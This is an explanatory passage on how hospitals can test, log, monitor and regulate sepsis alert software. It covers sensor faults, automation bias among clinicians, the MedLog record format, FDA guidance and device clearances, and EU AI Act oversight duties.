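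For each fault, the hospital should measure how much the score changes and how often the fault causes an alert that the clean data did not. It should also count lost alerts, so the test needs to include patients who have sepsis. The earlier example patient, with a heart rate of 130, a breathing rate of 30 and a systolic pressure of 95, has an estimated risk of 54%. If the monitor misses every other heartbeat and displays a heart rate of 65, the estimate falls to 15% and the alert disappears.

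Recovery time can matter more than the length of the fault. Suppose an electrode works loose at 2:00, falls off at 2:10 and goes back on at 2:50. If the software carries the last value forward, ten minutes of noise make the risk score wrong for 50 minutes. If the record doesn't receive a new heart rate until 6:00, the score is wrong for four hours. An alert at 2:10 may also mute further alerts about this patient for eight hours, so the system could be unable to send another until 10:10, even after the score has recovered. The test should therefore record when the score returns to normal and when the system can next send an alert.

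These results show what happens once a fault occurs. To estimate the burden on staff, the hospital also needs to know how often faults occur, which it could learn from a few weeks of nurses' notes on the sensors they fix. If ten-minute electrode faults cause an alert in 8% of test runs and the hospital has 30 such faults a day, it should expect them to cause two or three false alerts a day.

The hospital should set its limits before it sees the results. It might require that one minute of noise never causes an alert, and that the score recovers within five minutes of a correct reading. It should repeat the test after any update to the model, the monitors or the method for filling in missing values, since each can change who gets an alert.

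### Simulation and staged release

The next stage is to watch staff respond. Hospitals can also use the mannequin test described earlier, in which the true pulse is 88 and the monitor shows 176. Some of the test cases should have correct alerts, because staff who expect every alert to be false will seem better at rejecting false alerts than they are. In at least one case, the patient should be plainly getting worse with no alert.

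A small simulation can reveal a bad design, but it can't measure an error rate precisely. If 20 clinicians each get two alerts caused by faulty readings and order needless fluid in 12 of the 40 cases, the rate is 30%, with a margin of error of at least 14 points. Asking those who ordered fluid what they looked at first may be more useful. If most of them read the monitor and nobody felt the pulse, the hospital should change the alert screen before the launch.

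The hospital can then switch the alerts on in a few units while they keep running silently in the others. Choosing the order of units at random, as the Saudi trial did with its 45 wards, provides a fair comparison group at little extra cost. The hospital should compare antibiotic courses, fluid volumes and response-team calls, and have reviewers judge how many of the treated patients had sepsis.

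A single hospital can't expect to learn whether sepsis alerts save lives. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sepsis mortality from 10% to 9%, a study needs about 13,500 patients with sepsis in each group, and more if it randomises whole wards. A hospital with four such patients a day would take 18 years to enrol both groups. But it can set a limit for needless treatment in advance and stop the release of the alerts if the first units exceed it.

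### Logging each score

Someone who wants to know later why an alert fired needs a record of what the model received at the time. Noori and colleagues propose MedLog, a standard format that creates one record each time a medical AI model runs. It has nine fields. For the loose-electrode patient, they might contain the following:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Header | 02:10, with a unique event number |
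| Model | Name and version |
| User | The program that requested the score and the nurse who got the alert |
| Target | The patient |
| Inputs | Heart rate 176, breathing rate 38, systolic pressure 118 |
| Internal artifacts | How much each input raised the score |
| Outputs | Risk 83%, alert sent |
| Outcomes | Pulse of 88 counted at 02:16, no treatment, no sepsis on review |
| Feedback | "Faulty reading" |

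"Internal artifacts" here means by-products of the calculation, not sensor artefacts. The software can add the outcomes and feedback later, once they are known.

MedLog records the inputs the model received, so if the monitor's "Artifact" messages never reach the model, they will be missing from the log unless the hospital adds them. The waveform is also too large to store with every score, so MedLog allows a reference to it, which is useless if the monitoring network has deleted the waveform. A hospital should therefore save the waveform around each alert, perhaps 30 minutes of it. The hospital could then also count how many sepsis alerts start with a faulty reading.

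The format is practical on a small scale. The Bern pilot produced 223,840 records from 212 patients in 114 days. Clinicians had complained of frequent alarms just after admission, and 16.5% of all logged alarms came in the first hour. The hospital stopped notifying physicians of those alarms because staff were already at the bedside. The same rule would be riskier for sepsis. Early alarms in Bern were about as concentrated among patients who later deteriorated as among those who stayed stable, so the rule hides useful warnings along with useless ones.

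### Judging confirmations by whether the alert was right

A high acceptance rate could mean that staff trust a good system or that they follow a bad one. Suppose two wards each receive 100 alerts, 20 of them correct, and staff on each ward confirm 30. Those 30 could include all 20 correct alerts on one ward and none on the other.

| | Right alerts confirmed | Wrong alerts confirmed | Acceptance rate |
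|---|---|---|---|
| Ward A | 18 of 20 | 12 of 80 | 30% |
| Ward B | 6 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 30% |

Staff on Ward A can tell correct alerts from wrong ones. Staff on Ward B confirm 30% of both kinds, so their review adds nothing. The two wards would look identical on a dashboard that shows only the acceptance rate.

To separate them, reviewers must establish which alerts were right. Each month, they could examine a random sample of confirmed and dismissed alerts without seeing what the clinician decided. The sample should include dismissed alerts because some may be right. In a MedLog pilot in Ho Chi Minh City, a model predicted worsening tetanus from a wearable sensor. For one patient, clinicians dismissed or doubted five alerts that came in the six hours before the illness reached its most severe grade.

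Software may help with the reviewing. At the University of California San Diego, a language model used patients' records to answer questions from the SEP-1 sepsis measure. Noori and colleagues found that its repeated answers to the same question agreed 95.4% of the time overall, but only 86.4% of the time on whether the patient had an infection. Consistent answers can still be wrong, and the answers about infection, which matter most for judging an alert, were among the least consistent. A clinician should check those answers.

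The most direct measure of automation bias on a ward is the share of faulty-reading alerts that staff confirm. Staff won't press the "faulty reading" button for faults they miss, so reviewers also need to look at the saved waveforms of confirmed alerts.

### When the number of alerts drifts

A model can become less useful without any change to its software. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021) compared the weeks before and after the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases. Daily alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model rose by 43%, although the hospitals had fewer patients after postponing operations, so alerts per patient rose even more.

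Some of these extra alerts may have been correct. COVID-19 causes fever, fast breathing and low oxygen, and severe cases can meet the definition of sepsis. Hospitals had also postponed routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. But staff still had many more alerts to answer when the pandemic was already straining hospitals.

A hospital should track each unit's alerts per 100 patients, the share of alerts that are correct and the share that lead to treatment. A rise on only one unit may point to a bad batch of electrodes, while a rise on every unit suggests a new illness, a software update or a change in how staff record data. Counting the monitors' artefact messages for each bed would help to tell these causes apart.

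Automatic drift warnings can be false too. The Bern researchers used a cumulative sum, which adds up small deviations and triggers a warning when the total crosses a set line. This method briefly signalled that BEACON had become less accurate for one sex than the other. The signal faded, and the researchers think it probably came from the small number of patients in each 18-day period. A warning should prompt an investigation, but it isn't enough reason to retrain the model.

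### Which software the FDA regulates

In the United States, a 2016 law excludes clinical software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. In nonbinding guidance on clinical decision support, FDA (2026) explains how it interprets those criteria.

| | To be exempt, the software must | Typical sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | Not analyse medical images, signals or patterns | Fails if it uses frequent monitor readings |
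| Criterion 2 | Display, analyse or print medical information | Depends on the type of data, as with criterion 1 |
| Criterion 3 | Support or give recommendations to a health professional | Fails |
| Criterion 4 | Let the professional review the basis of the recommendation independently | Fails |

Software that fails any one criterion is a device. The agency treats a single blood pressure reading as medical information, but it treats hourly heart rate and oxygen readings as a pattern when software uses them to detect deterioration. Its examples of devices include software that detects sepsis and alerts a health professional.

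In the previous version, from 2022, FDA discussed automation bias under criterion 3 and argued that users are more likely to accept a single answer than to weigh a list of options. Software failed that criterion if it was for time-critical decisions or gave a risk score for a specific disease. In January 2026 the agency dropped the statement about risk scores and moved its discussion of automation bias and time pressure to criterion 4. It reasons that someone who has to act urgently is unlikely to have time to review why the software made a recommendation. On 29 January it also deleted a reference to time-critical decisions that the 6 January version had left under criterion 3.

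Lawyers disagree about how much this matters. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) treats the change as removing both factors, which would let more software avoid regulation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the overall approach to time-critical software is unchanged. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, agree that the move makes no practical difference, because software that fails either criterion is a device. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) also warns that time-critical tools are still more likely to be regulated.

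The agency's own example supports the view that little has changed for sepsis alerts. The boundary is less clear for other products. Software that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours is a device, while software that predicts future cardiovascular risk from ordinary clinical data may escape enforcement. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the agency doesn't say where the line falls between the two. A vendor might therefore try to present a sepsis score as a list of patients to watch over several days, and a hospital should check whether staff would use it that way.

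Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) objects that the agency supports its concern about automation bias with only a 2004 paper from an aeronautics institute. The criticism of the citation is fair, but the experiments with clinicians described earlier are better evidence that the bias exists. They give much less support to the agency's claim that urgency makes the bias worse, although none took place on a busy ward.

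### The device class for sepsis software

The FDA created a device class for sepsis software in April 2024, when it authorised the Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by the Chicago company Prenosis. The class, 21 CFR 880.6316, covers software that helps health professionals to predict or diagnose sepsis. It is in class II, the middle of three risk levels, so manufacturers have to meet "special controls" written for this type of product. In its order, FDA (2024) matches these controls to four risks:

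| Risk | Controls |
|---|---|
| Wrong risk category, leading to unnecessary, delayed or ineffective treatment | Clinical and laboratory-type testing, software checks, labelling, monitoring after launch |
| Bias, or poor performance in new populations | Clinical testing, labelling, monitoring after launch |
| Overreliance on the output, or misreading it | Tests with users, labelling, explanatory information beside the output |
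| Poor or missing input data, or unsupported equipment, leading to delayed or ineffective treatment | Clinical and laboratory-type testing, software checks, labelling, monitoring after launch |

The clinical test data must reflect the range of data quality the software is likely to receive in use. Manufacturers must also test how small changes to the inputs affect the output and what happens when inputs are missing. The label must warn against relying on the output alone to decide whether a patient has sepsis. After launch, the manufacturer must monitor performance in real use and have a procedure for telling users about it, so a hospital can reasonably ask for current figures.

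The agency's order links poor input data to delayed or ineffective treatment, but the same entry doesn't mention unnecessary treatment, which a false heart rate can cause. The order also doesn't require manufacturers to monitor overreliance after launch. They can meet its requirements on overreliance with user tests, labels and screen design, without measuring how often clinicians follow wrong alerts.

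### The clearance of Bayesian Health's product

The second route to market is the 510(k), in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Bayesian Health used this route for its Sepsis Flagging Device, the commercial version of TREWS, with ImmunoScore as the comparison. The FDA cleared the device on 30 April and published the company's summary of the evidence (FDA, 2026).

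The product uses 115 types of data from the record and displays a "Sepsis Risk High" flag, along with factors that may have contributed. It is cleared for adjunctive use, meaning alongside a clinician's assessment and other tests. Bayesian Health tested the product on 7,732 encounters at four US hospitals. Software first screened out patients who clearly did not have sepsis, and physicians then decided which of the others did.

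| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis that had a flag within 24 hours of onset | 185 of 233 (79.4%) |
| Encounters without sepsis that had no flag | 6,715 of 7,499 (89.5%) |
| Flags within 24 hours of the onset of sepsis | 221 of 1,895 (11.7%) |

The company had planned to show that the first two measures were both above 80%, even at the lower end of the margin of error. The first missed this target, with a range of 74.2% to 84.6%. The agency still cleared the product based on all the evidence, including the results for individual flags.

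About eight in nine flags were false or came at the wrong time. The result is better when counted by encounter, since roughly one in five flagged encounters involved sepsis and the other 784 did not. Some of the successful flags may have come after onset, because the window extends both before and after it. Those flags would count as detection but not as early warning.

The comparison with ImmunoScore is awkward because doctors order that test only when they already suspect sepsis. About 22% of the patients in its main analysis had sepsis, compared with 3% in the Bayesian Health study. The agency took this difference into account, but its finding of equivalence doesn't prove that the two products work equally well. The Bayesian Health inputs also include medications, procedures and consultation orders, which can reveal that a doctor already suspects sepsis. The company doesn't report accuracy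 before the first such order, the measure that showed the weakness of the original Epic model.

To test how input quality affects its product, Bayesian Health altered the inputs to simulate measurement variability. It also tested different rates of missing data and the effect of filling in the missing values. The company reports that the product performed as intended, but not how large the alterations were or how the product's flags changed. The product also passed its tests with users, but the company doesn't report whether the participants saw any false flags.

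### European rules on human oversight

The European Union's AI Act classes most sepsis software as high-risk. This is because EU medical device law generally requires an outside assessment of software that informs diagnosis or treatment, and the Act treats AI products that need such an assessment as high-risk.

Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. It names automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much, and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. They must also be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

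Awareness is the weakest of these protections, since people who know about automation bias still make mistakes because of it. Being able to disregard the output is more useful, but only if the hospital supports staff who do so. Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to give its overseers the necessary competence, training and authority. Adam Hart had no clear authority of that kind in Henderson.

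These duties don't apply yet because a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). Existing medical device law continues to apply in the meantime. A hospital that buys a system in 2027 will probably still be using it after that date, so it should ask now how the manufacturer plans to comply.

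### What the rules leave open about faulty inputs

No US or EU rule appears to require a sepsis system to detect a faulty sensor, display signal quality or withhold a score based on a doubtful reading. The rules cover input quality only in general terms. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those in their surroundings. The FDA requires tests with altered and missing inputs. Neither requirement specifies a test in which one loose electrode corrupts two vital signs for ten minutes.

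Testing a model with only small changes to its inputs can miss the large errors that a faulty sensor can cause. For the patient with the loose electrode, raising the heart rate by 5 and the breathing rate by 2 moves the invented model's estimate from 3% to about 4.5%, while the loose electrode moves it to 83%. A manufacturer that tried only the small changes could fairly report a stable output.

Missing data are also easier to handle than false data. The Sepsis ImmunoScore requires 12 specific inputs out of 22, according to a copy of the FDA's decision summary on the website of Innolitics, a consultancy. If any of the 12 is still missing after three and a half hours, the screen shows "No Result", but a false value counts as present. The sample screen in the summary shows a very high risk, and the first factor listed is a breathing rate of 63, taken more than four hours before the patient's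 blood pressure. The screen shows the value and its time, so an alert clinician could question it, but it does not warn that the number is unusual or old.

The FDA's clearest recommendation on faulty input data is that software should flag "missing, corrupted, or unexpected input data values" to the user. This recommendation is for meeting criterion 4, one of the conditions for software to be exempt from regulation as a device. The special controls for sepsis devices have no equivalent. Manufacturers could follow the recommendation anyway, and it would be a sensible addition to those controls.

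Incident reporting may miss problems that involve more than one device. Manufacturers have to report serious harm that their devices may have caused. But if a loose electrode triggers a false sepsis alert, the sepsis software has worked as designed and the monitor has no defect. Each company could reasonably conclude that the other company, or the hospital, is responsible for the incident.

Until the rules change, hospitals can put the missing requirements into their purchase contracts. They can ask for the results of a fault test like the one above, a signal-quality field in every log record, and the right to repeat the test after each update. If a vendor refuses the test, the hospital can still run it on its own recordings during the silent trial, before any clinician sees an alert.
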